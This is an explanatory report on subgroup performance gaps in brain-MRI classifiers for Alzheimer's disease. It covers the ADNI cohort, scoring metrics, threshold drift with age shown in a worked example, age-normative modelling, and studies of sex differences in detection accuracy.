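# Why brain-MRI classifiers perform unevenly across age, sex and disease stage

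## What the models do and how brains and scans differ

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio pulses to make pictures of the body's soft tissue. Doctors use brain MRI to look for tumours, strokes, inflammation and atrophy, which is the loss of tissue that comes with dementia and, more slowly, with age. Atrophy appears on a scan as shrunken structures and enlarged fluid spaces.

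Software can do part of the work of reading a brain scan. A classifier assigns the scan to a category, such as Alzheimer's disease or healthy. A segmentation program labels every voxel (the 3D pixel of a scan) as a tissue, structure or lesion. Adding up the voxels with the same label gives a volume, such as that of the hippocampus, a small curved structure deep in each temporal lobe that the brain needs to form new memories. Most programs for both jobs are now neural networks, which adjust many internal weights until their output agrees with labels that people supplied.

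A trained model often makes more errors in some patients than in others. Brains differ with age, sex and severity of disease, and scans differ with the machine and its settings. A difference in measured performance between groups of patients is called a subgroup gap. Some studies have found large gaps, and others have looked for gaps and found none. Most of the evidence concerns Alzheimer's disease, largely because researchers everywhere can use scans from a single research cohort, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI).

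### From scan to label

The brightness values in an MRI scan have no fixed unit, so readers rely on contrast, the difference in brightness between tissues. Contrast depends on both the tissue and the scanner settings. On a T1-weighted image, white matter (the brain's wiring) is light, grey matter (which holds most of the nerve cell bodies) is darker, and fluid is nearly black. This contrast makes T1 weighting the usual choice for measuring anatomy, although in young babies grey matter looks lighter than white matter. On a T2-weighted image, fluid is bright, and so is much diseased tissue, which tends to hold more water. FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) is a T2-weighted scan that suppresses the signal from free fluid, so that a lesion beside the fluid-filled ventricles stands out. The current ADNI protocol, described in *Design and validation of the ADNI MR protocol*, includes all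 three.

Software rarely works on the raw scan. An early step is usually intensity correction, because a scanner picks up signal unevenly and the same tissue can look brighter on one side of the head than on the other. The program estimates a smooth brightness field across the image and removes it. The scan is then aligned to a template, a standard reference brain, so that a given coordinate means roughly the same place in everybody. Linear alignment shifts, rotates and rescales the whole head, while non-linear alignment also bends the brain locally until it fits. Another program removes the skull and scalp. Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, took scans that ADNI had already corrected for intensity, aligned them non-linearly and then removed the skull. They chose non-linear alignment because they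 had previously found it best for networks with few training scans.

Rescaling every head to one size during preprocessing hides a real difference between people, and some preprocessing tools make more mistakes on shrunken brains. *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (Petersen, Feragen and colleagues, 2022) points out that templates and atlases are made from scans of particular people, so a model trained only on women still absorbs some information about men through preprocessing.

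After that the road forks. One option is to measure a few volumes and feed them to a simple formula. Petersen and colleagues used logistic regression:

P(AD) = σ(θ₁·Age + θ₂·ICV + θ₃·HCV + θ₄·ECV)

Here ICV is the volume inside the skull, HCV the hippocampal volume and ECV the volume of the entorhinal cortex, a strip of cortex next to the hippocampus. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the four weights θ. A convolutional neural network instead learns its own features from the whole image, using layers of small filters that slide across it. The network in the same study had 337,000 weights. With 379 people in each combined training and validation set, logistic regression scored significantly better than the network on average, though Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets might change this.

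Measured volumes also have a weakness, because they depend on who or what does the measuring. Nobis, Manohar and colleagues (2019), in *Hippocampal volume across age*, compared two tools from the same software library on scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The average hippocampal volume was 3.86 ml with one and 4.29 ml with the other. Cramer, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Intensity-Based Assessment of Hippocampal Segmentation Algorithms Using Paired Precontrast and Postcontrast MRI*, ran six programs on 242 scans and got averages from 4.0 to 5.5 ml, depending on the program and its settings. These differences matter because the normal range is narrow. Using the Nobis charts, Cramer and colleagues found that losing 1 ml, about 20–25% of the volume, moves a 65-year-old woman from the 80th percentile for her age to the 5th.

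### Who counts as a patient

ADNI began in 2003 as a public-private partnership to test whether scans, other biological markers and clinical assessment could together track the progression of early Alzheimer's disease. More than 4,000 publications have drawn on it. According to ADNI, the current phase involves more than 60 research centres in the United States and Canada and will enrol up to 1,500 people.

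The labels come from a clinical examination at screening. Two instruments do much of the work: the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of memory, attention and orientation, and the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), on which 0 means no dementia and 3 means severe dementia. *Conversion to Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer's Disease Dementia Related to Apathy* gives the entry rules for participants, who are between 55 and 90 years old:

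- Healthy controls score 24–30 on the MMSE and 0 on the CDR, with no objective memory loss.
- People with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) also score 24–30 on the MMSE, but 0.5 on the CDR. They have objective memory loss and otherwise preserved abilities.
- People with Alzheimer's dementia score 20–26 on the MMSE and 0.5 or 1 on the CDR, and meet clinical criteria for probable Alzheimer's disease.

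An MMSE score of 25 is therefore possible in all three groups, and a CDR of 0.5 in two of them. The distinction between MCI and dementia depends on a clinician's judgement of how well the patient functions in daily life, so some of a classifier's apparent errors may be labelling errors.

MCI progresses to Alzheimer's disease in some people and not in others, so researchers usually split it by whether it later progressed. Petersen and colleagues labelled a person's MCI progressive if a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease followed within five years. They labelled it stable if no such diagnosis followed and the person had at least one valid diagnosis from years three to five.

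ADNI also excludes many people. *Influence of alpha‐synuclein on glucose metabolism in Alzheimer's disease continuum* lists the exclusions, which include other significant neurological disease, signs of stroke or other focal lesions on the scan, psychiatric disorders and unstable medical conditions. Ordinary memory clinics see many patients with these problems. Recruitment has been narrow in other ways too. The current phase aims to draw 50–60% of its new participants from under-represented populations, which ADNI defines partly by ethnocultural background and having 12 or fewer years of education.

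### Scoring a model

A classifier gives each scan a score, usually between 0 and 1, and calls the scan abnormal if the score is above a chosen decision threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients the model correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. Petersen and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the geometric mean of the two, √(sensitivity × specificity), on a set of scans they had held back for this purpose.

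Plain accuracy is misleading when one group is larger than the other. One dataset contained 648 healthy people and 335 with Alzheimer's disease, so a program that labeled everyone healthy would be right 66% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, would be 50%, the same as guessing at random.

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random patient scores higher than a random healthy person, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Two groups can have the same AUC but very different sensitivity at the same threshold if one group's scores are lower overall.

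Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model states and the frequencies observed. Of all the people to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 70% probability of disease, about 70% have it. For segmentation the usual measure is the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap between the automatic segmentation A and a reference segmentation B:

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

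If each marks 100 voxels as hippocampus and they agree on 80, the score is 0.8.

### What age does to a healthy brain

*Brain charts for the human lifespan* (Bethlehem, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2022) gives the broadest picture of normal change, drawn from 123,984 scans of 101,457 people aged from 115 days after conception to 100 years. Cortical grey matter volume peaks at 5.9 years and then declines almost linearly. White matter volume grows until 28.7 years, and its decline speeds up after 50. The ventricles change little in size from about age 2 to 30, then grow slowly, and expand exponentially from the sixth decade. Their size varies most between people at the very end of life.

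In *Evans' Index and Frontal and Occipital Horn Ratio*, Cantré, Bülow and colleagues (2026) report the volume in millilitres of the lateral ventricles, the brain's two largest ventricles, in 2,988 adults from a random population sample in north-eastern Germany.

| Age | Women, mean (ml) | Men, mean (ml) | All, mean (standard deviation) | All, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 14.3 | 19.1 | 17.0 (8.3) | 33.2 |
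| 40–49 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 19.3 (8.6) | 35.8 |
| 60–69 | 23.5 | 30.7 | 26.7 (10.6) | 48.1 |
| 70–79 | 28.4 | 38.4 | 33.4 (12.9) | 56.5 |
| 80 and over | 36.2 | 44.9 | 41.1 (11.0) | 61.2 |

The average person in their seventies has ventricles as large as those at the 95th percentile for people in their twenties. The table's oldest age group includes only 37 people.

The hippocampus shrinks over the same years. In UK Biobank, Nobis and colleagues found that the loss speeds up at about 63 to 65, but estimates of the rate in later life vary. In *Characterization of Brain Volume Changes in Aging Individuals With Normal Cognition*, Fujita, Mori and colleagues (2023) scanned 653 Japanese adults about once a year for more than a decade. They measured a loss of 0.3% a year in people in their forties, rising to 0.7% in people in their eighties. In *Stable individual differences dominate adult brain volume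 variation until later life*, Grødem, Vidal-Pineiro and colleagues (2026) put the loss at around 1% a year after 60, and a meta-analysis that Nobis and colleagues cite gives 1.4%. The Japanese participants may have lost less partly because people who attend a health check every year for ten years are probably fitter than most.

Grødem and colleagues also studied where differences between people come from by fitting a model of individual change to 18,520 scans of 8,311 healthy adults. At 60, about 87% of the variation in hippocampal volume reflects how large the hippocampus was at 30, after adjusting for sex and head size. By 80 that share has dropped to 45%, because people have aged at different speeds. Ventricle volumes diverge much earlier. A small hippocampus at 65 may have shrunk or may always have been small, and a classifier that gets one scan per person cannot tell which from the volume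 alone.

### Where Alzheimer's disease overlaps with ageing

Alzheimer's atrophy typically starts in the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus, in the medial temporal lobe, then spreads through the rest of the temporal lobe and beyond. The motor cortex is among the last regions the disease affects, so Klingenberg and colleagues used it as a comparison region. The ventricles widen as the tissue around them disappears.

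Alzheimer's disease changes many of the same structures as age does, but faster. Grødem and colleagues cite hippocampal losses that often exceed 3.5% a year in patients. Hippocampal volumes in patients and healthy people still overlap. Nobis and colleagues quote ADNI averages of 3.57 ml for healthy controls, 3.26 ml for MCI and 2.97 ml for Alzheimer's disease, and estimate that the two patient averages would fall between the 5th and 25th percentiles of healthy UK Biobank participants. The 0.31 ml difference between controls and people with MCI is also smaller than the 0.42 ml difference between the two measuring tools. Ventricle size is no better as a marker, and *A review of applications of automated ventricular parcellation from magnetic resonance imaging* describes the definition of abnormal enlargement in cognitive disorders as an open problem.

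The hippocampal percentiles of Nobis and colleagues come from UK Biobank, whose volunteers are healthier than the general British population. According to *Intracranial volume*, more than 96% of the volunteers who had a brain scan were white.

### Men's and women's brains

Ritchie, Cox and colleagues (2018), in *Sex Differences in the Adult Human Brain*, measured 5,216 UK Biobank participants aged 44 to 77. Total brain volume averaged 1,116 cm³ in women and 1,234 cm³ in men. After adjustment for age and ethnicity, the gap was 1.41 standard deviations, which is large for human biology. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the curves still share about half their area, and a randomly chosen man has a larger brain than a randomly chosen woman about 84% of the time. Men's brain volumes also vary more than women's.

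Much of the difference between the sexes is overall size. Men's hippocampi are bigger, but the difference disappears after adjusting for total brain volume. Women's cortex was thicker in 47 of the 68 areas that Ritchie and colleagues examined, by a modest 0.22 standard deviations on average. *Considerations in Alzheimer's Disease in Women* reports that fewer regions differ in thickness between the sexes in MCI, and none do in established Alzheimer's dementia.

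Ordinary differences in anatomy can produce a subgroup gap even without a neural network, as ventricle data show. Radiologists have long used Evans' Index, the width of the front part of the ventricles divided by the inner width of the skull, and treat anything above 0.3 as enlarged. Cantré and colleagues checked this rule against measured ventricle volumes, counting the top 5% of each sex as enlarged. The index ranked people about equally well in both sexes, with an AUC of 0.927 in men and 0.919 in women. However, the 0.3 cut-off identified 66% of the enlarged ventricles in men and 33% in women, because women's index values tend to be lower.

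That gap comes from judging women against other women, and its size would differ if a single volume limit applied to both sexes. Which standard is right is a clinical question that cannot be answered from the index. Lowering the cut-off to 0.273 would have caught 83% of the enlarged ventricles in women, but specificity would have fallen from 98.6% to 87.0%.

### Three ways the data can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It has at least three kinds, which harm the model's performance in different ways.

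The anatomy or the images can differ from those in the training data. Klingenberg and colleagues trained their network on 3-tesla scans of people aged about 75 on average, so a 1.5-tesla scan of a 50-year-old would differ in both ways. Scores can then shift in any direction, and the model may no longer reliably rank patients above healthy people.

The prevalence of the disease can also change, for example when a model moves from a research cohort in which a third of people have Alzheimer's disease to a screening programme in which 3% do. If sensitivity is 80% and specificity 90% in both places, four in five of the people the model flags in the cohort have the disease, compared with one in five in the screening programme. The model still ranks people as well as before, but it is no longer well calibrated because the probabilities it gives are far too high.

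Finally, the same diagnostic label can mean different things in different collections. *Association between brain volume and depression in Alzheimer's disease* uses criteria from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center, another American research collection. Healthy controls need an MMSE score of at least 27, while Alzheimer's patients need a score of 24 or less and a CDR of 1 or more. Someone with an MMSE of 25 and a CDR of 0.5 can be classed as an Alzheimer's patient in ADNI but not under these criteria. A model's error rate therefore changes when it is moved from one collection to the other, even if the brains and scanners stay the same.

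Groups within a single dataset can also differ in these ways. Among the people in the ADNI sample assembled by Petersen and colleagues who were either healthy or had Alzheimer's disease, 39% of the men and 30% of the women had the disease. In the general population, it is more common in women. A network that can detect a person's sex from the scan could therefore gain a little accuracy in ADNI by treating being male as a sign of disease, and it would still do so in clinics where the disease is more common in women.

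## Older brains and the shared decision threshold

Ageing and Alzheimer's disease change many of the same brain structures, so classifier scores rise with age in both healthy people and patients. Most dementia classifiers use one decision threshold for every age, so a model that separates patients from healthy people equally well at 65 and 85 can still wrongly flag more healthy people at 85 and miss more patients at 65.

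### Why healthy older people score higher

Hwang, Abdulkadir and colleagues (2022) measured this drift in *Disentangling Alzheimer's disease neurodegeneration from typical brain ageing using machine learning*. They measured 145 brain regions in scans from four research cohorts, including ADNI. They then trained a support vector machine, an algorithm that finds the boundary best separating two groups, on 718 people with Alzheimer's disease and 718 cognitively normal people. A scan's score is its distance from that boundary. The two groups had almost the same average age, so age could do little to help the algorithm separate them. Even so, the score rose with age among 2,388 cognitively normal people, with a correlation of 0.33.

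Matching the ages of the training groups keeps a model from treating every sign of age as a sign of disease, but it does not help with regions that both aging and disease change. Hwang and colleagues give two examples, the middle temporal gyrus and the inferior lateral ventricle, which is the part of the ventricle beside the hippocampus. A classifier that left out such regions would lose much of its evidence of disease.

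Some of the drift may reflect real disease. Amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in Alzheimer's disease, builds up years before symptoms, and the share of cognitively normal people who have it grows with age. Hwang and colleagues trained a second model whose controls all had clearly normal amyloid levels, and the correlation between score and age fell from 0.33 to 0.23. They also changed the patient group, requiring abnormal amyloid and adding people with milder or no symptoms, so the change in controls may not explain the whole drop.

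A general-population study points more towards ordinary ageing. In *Advanced brain aging*, Habes, Janowitz and colleagues (2016) applied an Alzheimer's classifier to 2,705 people aged 20 to 90 in north-eastern Germany. Among those over 65, they compared 179 people whose brains looked old for their age with 191 whose brains looked young for it. Higher scores on the classifier mean a more Alzheimer's-like brain. The older-looking group averaged −2.05 and the younger-looking group −2.81, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. Habes and colleagues attribute this gap largely to the temporal regions where the ageing and Alzheimer's patterns of atrophy overlap.

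In people aged 65 and over, a genetic risk score for Alzheimer's disease, built from 19 gene variants, was associated with the Alzheimer's score but not with the brain-ageing score. If hidden Alzheimer's disease were the main reason some brains looked old, the genetic score should have been associated with both. But this test included only 372 people and could easily have missed a weak association.

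Patients' volumes also change with age. *Global and Medial Temporal MRI Morphometry in Alzheimer's Disease* plots hippocampal volume, adjusted for head size, against age. Patients' volumes are lower than healthy people's throughout the age range, in both men and women.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a classifier's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every group. Younger healthy people average 0 and younger patients average 2. Ageing adds 0.8 to both averages, so older healthy people average 0.8 and older patients average 2.8. The model classifies any scan scoring above 1.5 as abnormal.

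| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, healthy people | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average score, patients | 2 | 2.8 |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 7% | 24% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 83% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the model flags 69% of young patients, because the threshold is half a standard deviation below their average. Among older patients, the threshold is 1.3 standard deviations below the average, so the model flags 90%. The average score of healthy people is also 0.8 standard deviations closer to the threshold in the older group. As a result, the false-positive rate, which is the share of healthy people wrongly flagged (1 minus specificity), more than triples.

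AUC does not register any of this. It depends only on the distance between the two averages, which is 2 in both groups:

AUC = Φ(2/√2) = 0.92

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves the order within the group unchanged, so the group's AUC stays the same. Balanced accuracy barely changes either, because the older group's higher sensitivity mostly offsets its lower specificity. Reporting either measure by age would therefore suggest that the model treats both groups alike, even though it misses 31% of younger patients and wrongly flags 24% of healthy older people.

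Pooling everyone does not reveal the shift either. If the four groups are the same size, the overall AUC is 0.91. The model ranks a younger patient above an older healthy person only 80% of the time, but it ranks an older patient above a younger healthy person 98% of the time, and these differences nearly cancel out in the overall AUC.

The same score also corresponds to a different chance of illness in younger and older people. If half of each group is ill, a younger person who scores 1.5 has a 73% chance of being ill, and an older person with that score has a 35% chance. A model that assigned the same probability to both would be wrong for both.

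### The same pattern in real models

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) looked for shifts like this in 133 models for chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images. None were for brain MRI, but the study shows how common the problem is. Each model used a single threshold, set to catch 80% of the positive images in a validation set.

Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant AUC gap between any patient groups they compared in the skin and retinal models. But all eight skin models and all eight retinal models had significant age gaps in both sensitivity and false-positive rate. The gap between the age bands with the highest and lowest false-positive rates was typically 32 percentage points for skin images and 42 for retinal images. In the chest X-ray models, by contrast, AUC varied significantly with age in 101 of 117 cases, and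 in 64 when comparisons were limited to single hospitals, so age can affect how well a model ranks patients as well as its errors at the threshold.

A gap in AUC can be real even if it is not statistically significant. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that their tests needed an AUC gap of about 0.07 to 0.08 to detect a difference by skin type, or by race on the retinal images, so they could have missed smaller gaps.

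The most direct evidence on brain MRI comes from *A4-MR* (D'souza, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A4-MR is a foundation model, a large model pretrained on many scans and then adapted to particular tasks. Its developers at GE HealthCare trained it on about 50,000 MRI studies from all over the body, roughly half of them with radiologists' reports. To test it on dementia, they kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on its output.

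The test used one T1-weighted scan from each of 1,731 ADNI participants: 339 with Alzheimer's disease, 871 with MCI and 521 cognitively normal. D'souza and colleagues randomly split the participants 50 times, with about 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They averaged each person's scores over the runs in which that person was in the test set, so no score came from a classifier trained on that person's scan. The most accurate version used only the image features from boxes that A4-MR placed around the hippocampus, the amygdala and the inferior lateral ventricle on each side.

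The AUC for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition was nearly identical across age groups, at 0.889 in people under 70, 0.888 in people aged 70 to 79 and 0.899 in people aged 80 and over. However, 339 patients split across three age groups are too few to rule out a true difference of a few hundredths.

With one threshold for everyone, the model's sensitivity to Alzheimer's disease was 57% in people under 70 and 83% in people aged 70 and over. Its false-positive rate was 0% in the younger group and 17% in the older one. Every other model that D'souza and colleagues tested on ADNI also flagged older patients and controls more often than younger ones.

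These numbers fit the worked example well. If patients' scores follow a bell curve, a rise in sensitivity from 57% to 83% corresponds to a shift of about 0.8 standard deviations. The same shift would lower the false-positive rate from 17% in older people to about 4% in younger people. The observed rate in younger people was 0%, but the difference could be due to chance if few of the controls were under 70, so it doesn't show that the model never gives false positives in younger people.

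The finding is easier to believe because it counts against the developers' own product as well as its rivals. It probably understates the effect in an ordinary memory clinic, because ADNI excludes people with many of the illnesses that become more common with age, some of which shrink the brain. D'souza and colleagues conclude that any model used on brain MRI needs calibration that accounts for age. They say calibration should also account for the scanning protocol, because the model's flagging rates shifted with the scanner's field strength, though not with the patient's sex.

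### Whether ranking also gets worse with age

Using a different threshold for each age would fully correct the age difference in performance if ageing only shifted the model's scores. It would not be enough if the model also became worse at telling patients from healthy people as they age, and the evidence on whether this happens is mixed.

Of the models D'souza and colleagues compared, only MRI-CORE had a significant gap between age groups for Alzheimer's disease, at 10.5 points on a 100-point AUC scale. All the models used the same people and the same splits, so the gap probably has more to do with the features MRI-CORE extracts than with older brains in general.

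Prognosis seems to be harder in older people. *Dual-Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Prognostication* (Moayedikia, Fin and Wiil, 2025) describes a model that predicts how soon a person will develop dementia. It uses the levels of Alzheimer's proteins in spinal fluid and facts such as age, sex and education, but not MRI. The researchers scored it with the C-index, the equivalent of AUC for the time to an event. The C-index measures how often, in a pair of people, the one with the higher predicted risk develops dementia first.

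The C-index was 0.830 in 923 people aged up to 70 and 0.760 in 1,034 people over 70. Moayedikia and colleagues give three reasons: older people more often die of something else before dementia can develop, they have more other illnesses, and their disease follows more varied courses. The first reason applies only to predicting future dementia, not to labelling a current scan. The other two could also affect an MRI classifier, because a brain with both Alzheimer's disease and damaged blood vessels has atrophy from two sources.

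An MRI study found no such decline. In *Generalizable deep learning model for early Alzheimer's disease detection from structural MRIs*, Liu, Masurkar and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional network on ADNI. They then tested how well it separated cognitively normal people from those with either MCI or mild Alzheimer's dementia, using 1,522 people from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) collection. The overall AUC was 0.851.

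Age could have inflated that figure. The cognitively normal people in the test set averaged 69.1 years, against 74.4 for people with MCI and 73.9 for people with dementia. If ages follow bell curves with the spreads that Liu and colleagues report, a network that had learned only to estimate age would rank a person with dementia above a cognitively normal person about 65% of the time, which is an AUC of about 0.65. Liu and colleagues split the test set at its median age of 70 and found an AUC of 0.852 in the younger half and 0.861 in the older half, so the age difference between the groups explains little of the result.

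A split at 70 puts the very old in a large group with people in their early seventies, so a decline in performance that starts at 85 would barely affect the group's average. The comparison also measures only ranking. The worked example would produce equal AUCs in the two halves, so equal AUCs don't show that one threshold works equally well for both.

### Adding age as an input

The simplest repair is to give the model the patient's age. In the worked example, with half of each group ill, the correct formula for the log-odds of disease (the logarithm of the chance of being ill divided by the chance of being well) is:

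log-odds = 2 × score − 2 − 1.6 × old

Here "old" is 1 for an older person and 0 for a younger one. The weight on age is negative because the same amount of atrophy is weaker evidence of disease in an older person. This formula is equivalent to raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.3 for older people, and gives both groups a sensitivity of 69% and a false-positive rate of 7%.

The weight on age also depends on how common the disease is at each age. Alzheimer's disease is much more common at older ages, which raises an older person's log-odds before anyone looks at the scan. In the example, if the odds of disease were about five times as high in the older group, the two effects would cancel out and the best weight on age would be zero. A score of 1.5 would then mean the same probability of disease at both ages. The error rates would still be unequal, because no single threshold can equalize both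 the error rates and the probability that a score represents.

A weight learned from one collection of scans may therefore be wrong for another. In the ADNI scans that Liu and colleagues used, healthy people averaged 77.3 years old and patients 76.5. A model trained on these scans learns to discount atrophy in older people but learns almost nothing about the disease becoming more common with age. In their NACC sample, healthy people were about five years younger than patients, so a model trained on it would also learn to associate age itself with disease. Both models would need recalibrating before use in a clinic with a different mix of ages.

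### Scoring against age norms

The other approach is to compare each person with healthy people of the same age. Statisticians call this normative modelling, and it works like a child's growth chart. For a measurement x, such as hippocampal volume, the model estimates the average μ and the standard deviation σ in healthy people of each age and sex, and then computes

z = (x − μ(age, sex)) / σ(age, sex)

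The value z is the number of standard deviations by which the person differs from the average for healthy people of the same age and sex, and it converts into a percentile. Because σ can change with age, the method also allows for healthy brains varying more in later life, which a fixed subtraction does not.

Cantré and colleagues' measurements from north-eastern Germany show how much a ventricle volume's percentile depends on age. A volume of 48 ml is at the 95th percentile for people in their sixties. For people aged 80 and over, who average 41.1 ml with a standard deviation of 11.0 ml, it is at roughly the 74th percentile (z = 0.63).

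*Towards validation in clinical routine* gives an example of a clinical version. It divides the volume of the inferior lateral ventricle by the volume of the hippocampus, a ratio that rises as the ventricle expands and the hippocampus shrinks, and compares the result with those of 1,903 people who had no cognitive complaints. Values up to the 90th percentile for the person's age count as normal, values from the 90th to the 99th are treated with caution, and anything higher is abnormal. By construction, about 1% of healthy people fall in the abnormal range at every age, so the false-positive rate no longer rises with age, but the method does not hold sensitivity constant.

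Newer charts draw on far more people. *Generalizable MRI normative modelling to detect age-inappropriate neurodegeneration* uses data from 56,173 people to build norms for cortical thickness and for the volumes of the hippocampus and amygdala. It tests them on 351 patients whose Alzheimer's disease was confirmed by examining brain tissue, which is more reliable than a clinical diagnosis. *BrainChart hippocampal volume age, sex and TIV adjusted centile scores* starts from the lifespan scans that Bethlehem and colleagues gathered and adds a correction for each new study, because scanners and measuring software can shift every volume in a dataset up or down.

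A large reference sample can still give poor norms for the very old if it includes few of them. The oldest age group in the German ventricle study had only 37 people, so its 95th percentile depended on the two or three largest values. *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* examines this problem by varying the reference sample's size and mix of ages, using Alzheimer's disease as a test case.

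Age norms also correct only for a person's age in years. Habes and colleagues compared two groups of over-65s selected after removing the effect of age, and the groups' Alzheimer's scores still differed by 0.8 standard deviations. Brains that looked old for their age were more common in smokers and in people who took drugs for high blood pressure or diabetes. The brain of a 75-year-old with these risks but without Alzheimer's disease can look abnormal even when compared with perfect norms for 75-year-olds.

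### When age adjustment hides disease

Age adjustment discounts atrophy that is typical for a person's age, but some of that atrophy may come from disease. One reason is that some people in any reference group of "healthy" older volunteers are in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease. Hwang and colleagues had amyloid measurements for 3,257 scans of cognitively normal people, and only 1,810 (56%) were clearly negative, though many of the rest were borderline because the cut-offs were deliberately strict. Norms based on such groups count early disease as normal ageing, and the distortion grows with age.

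Suppose that, in the worked example, a quarter of the older "healthy" reference group has hidden disease that adds 1 to their scores. The group's average rises from 0.8 to 1.05 and its standard deviation from 1 to 1.09. A rule that flags anyone more than 1.5 standard deviations above the norm would then put the threshold for older people at 2.7 instead of 2.3, and sensitivity would fall from 69% to 55%. Screening the reference group for amyloid avoids this, but it requires a PET scan or spinal-fluid sample from every volunteer and shrinks the sample at ages where volunteers are already scarce.

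Even with perfect norms, raising the threshold to reduce false alarms means missing more patients. Among 1,000 older people, 100 of whom have the disease, the model in the example finds 90 patients and wrongly flags 218 healthy people at the shared threshold of 1.5. At the adjusted threshold of 2.3, it finds 69 patients and wrongly flags 60 healthy people. The adjustment spares 158 people an unnecessary follow-up, but the model misses 21 more patients. Whether that is a good trade depends on the follow-up. Most clinicians would probably accept the shared threshold's extra false alarms if the follow-up is a blood test, but they may not if it is a lumbar puncture.

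Atrophy that is normal for someone's age can still impair them. Hwang and colleagues tried to separate aging from Alzheimer's disease by scoring each scan for both brain age and Alzheimer's. Researchers usually train brain-age models only on healthy people. This model's training data also included people with Alzheimer's, whose atrophy made the affected regions poor predictors of age, so the model relied more on regions that the disease largely spares. The correlation between the brain-age gap (estimated brain age minus actual age) and the Alzheimer's score was originally 0.51. It was 0.06 with the new training and an amyloid-based Alzheimer's score. Subtracting the part of the Alzheimer's score that brain age could predict then reduced the score's correlation with age in cognitively normal people from 0.23 to 0.11.

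The adjusted score correlated with amyloid levels about as strongly as the original score did, but less strongly with patients' performance on cognitive tests. Among people with MCI or Alzheimer's disease, the strength of the correlation with the MMSE fell from 0.61 to 0.54. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that ordinary brain ageing contributes to patients' symptoms. The adjusted score is better for deciding whether a patient's atrophy comes from Alzheimer's disease, while the original gives a better idea of how impaired the patient is.

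## Sex differences in Alzheimer's detection

Age mostly shifts a classifier's scores without changing how well they rank patients above healthy people. In the best-known study of sex differences, however, a network's ranking was less accurate among men than among women, even though it had trained on equal numbers of both. Later studies of the same cohort have found smaller gaps, no gap, or a gap in the other direction, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

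### A gap despite balanced training

Klingenberg and colleagues began with 573 ADNI participants who were healthy or had Alzheimer's disease at their first visit, leaving out anyone whose diagnosis later changed. Because younger women were over-represented, the researchers split each diagnostic group into five-year age bands and removed people at random until each band had as many women as men. This left 432 people, 306 healthy and 126 with Alzheimer's disease, and half of each group were women.

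They trained a small convolutional network on 306 of the 432 people, used 63 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the other 63. With so few people, the result depends heavily on who ends up in which set, so they repeated the procedure with ten random splits, training five networks on each. The performance figures below are averages over all 50 networks. The last three rows give the patients' average symptom scores in one of the ten datasets. The CDR sum of boxes adds up the separate parts of the Clinical Dementia Rating, and ADAS13 is a longer test of memory, language and other abilities.

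| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 87.6% | 79.1% |
| Sensitivity | 83.8% | 71.1% |
| Specificity | 91.4% | 87.0% |
| AUC | 0.950 | 0.862 |
| CDR sum of boxes (higher is worse) | 4.63 | 4.68 |
| ADAS13 (higher is worse) | 30.6 | 31.6 |
| MMSE (lower is worse) | 22.9 | 22.8 |

If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUC of 0.950 means that the average scores of patients and healthy people lie 2.3 standard deviations apart, while an AUC of 0.862 means they lie only 1.5 apart. Separate thresholds for men and women could not have closed this gap. Lowering the threshold for men would have raised their sensitivity to the women's level, but it would also have added false alarms among men, who already had more of them than women.

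The symptom scores rule out one simple explanation for the gap, that the female patients were more severely ill. CDR and MMSE scores did not differ significantly between the sexes in any of the ten datasets. On ADAS13, male patients did slightly worse in six of the ten, which should have made them easier to detect.

To find out what the network relied on, Klingenberg and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the network's score for Alzheimer's disease and passes it back through the layers, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it:

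R(i←j) = Rⱼ × z⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₖ z⁺ₖⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and z⁺ᵢⱼ is the positive contribution to unit j from unit i in the layer below. The voxels' relevance adds up to the original score, so the result maps where in the brain the score came from. In both sexes the entorhinal cortex, hippocampus and amygdala had the most relevance per voxel, and the motor cortex had some of the least. The average maps for men and women looked alike, but relevance per voxel was consistently higher in women and varied more from patient to patient in men. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 10–30% larger in men across the regions examined.

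### Changing the share of women in training

A year earlier, Petersen and colleagues had tested whether brain-MRI classifiers do worse on whichever sex is scarce in their training data, as studies had found for chest X-ray classifiers. They drew five test sets of 100 people from ADNI, each with equal numbers of men and women and of patients and healthy people. For each test set, they assembled training sets of 379 other people in which women made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Patients made up 34.1% of every training set.

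They trained 125 versions of their four-variable logistic regression and 50 versions of their 3D convolutional network, all without data from people with MCI. They also tested every model on 514 people with MCI, 254 of whom progressed to Alzheimer's disease.

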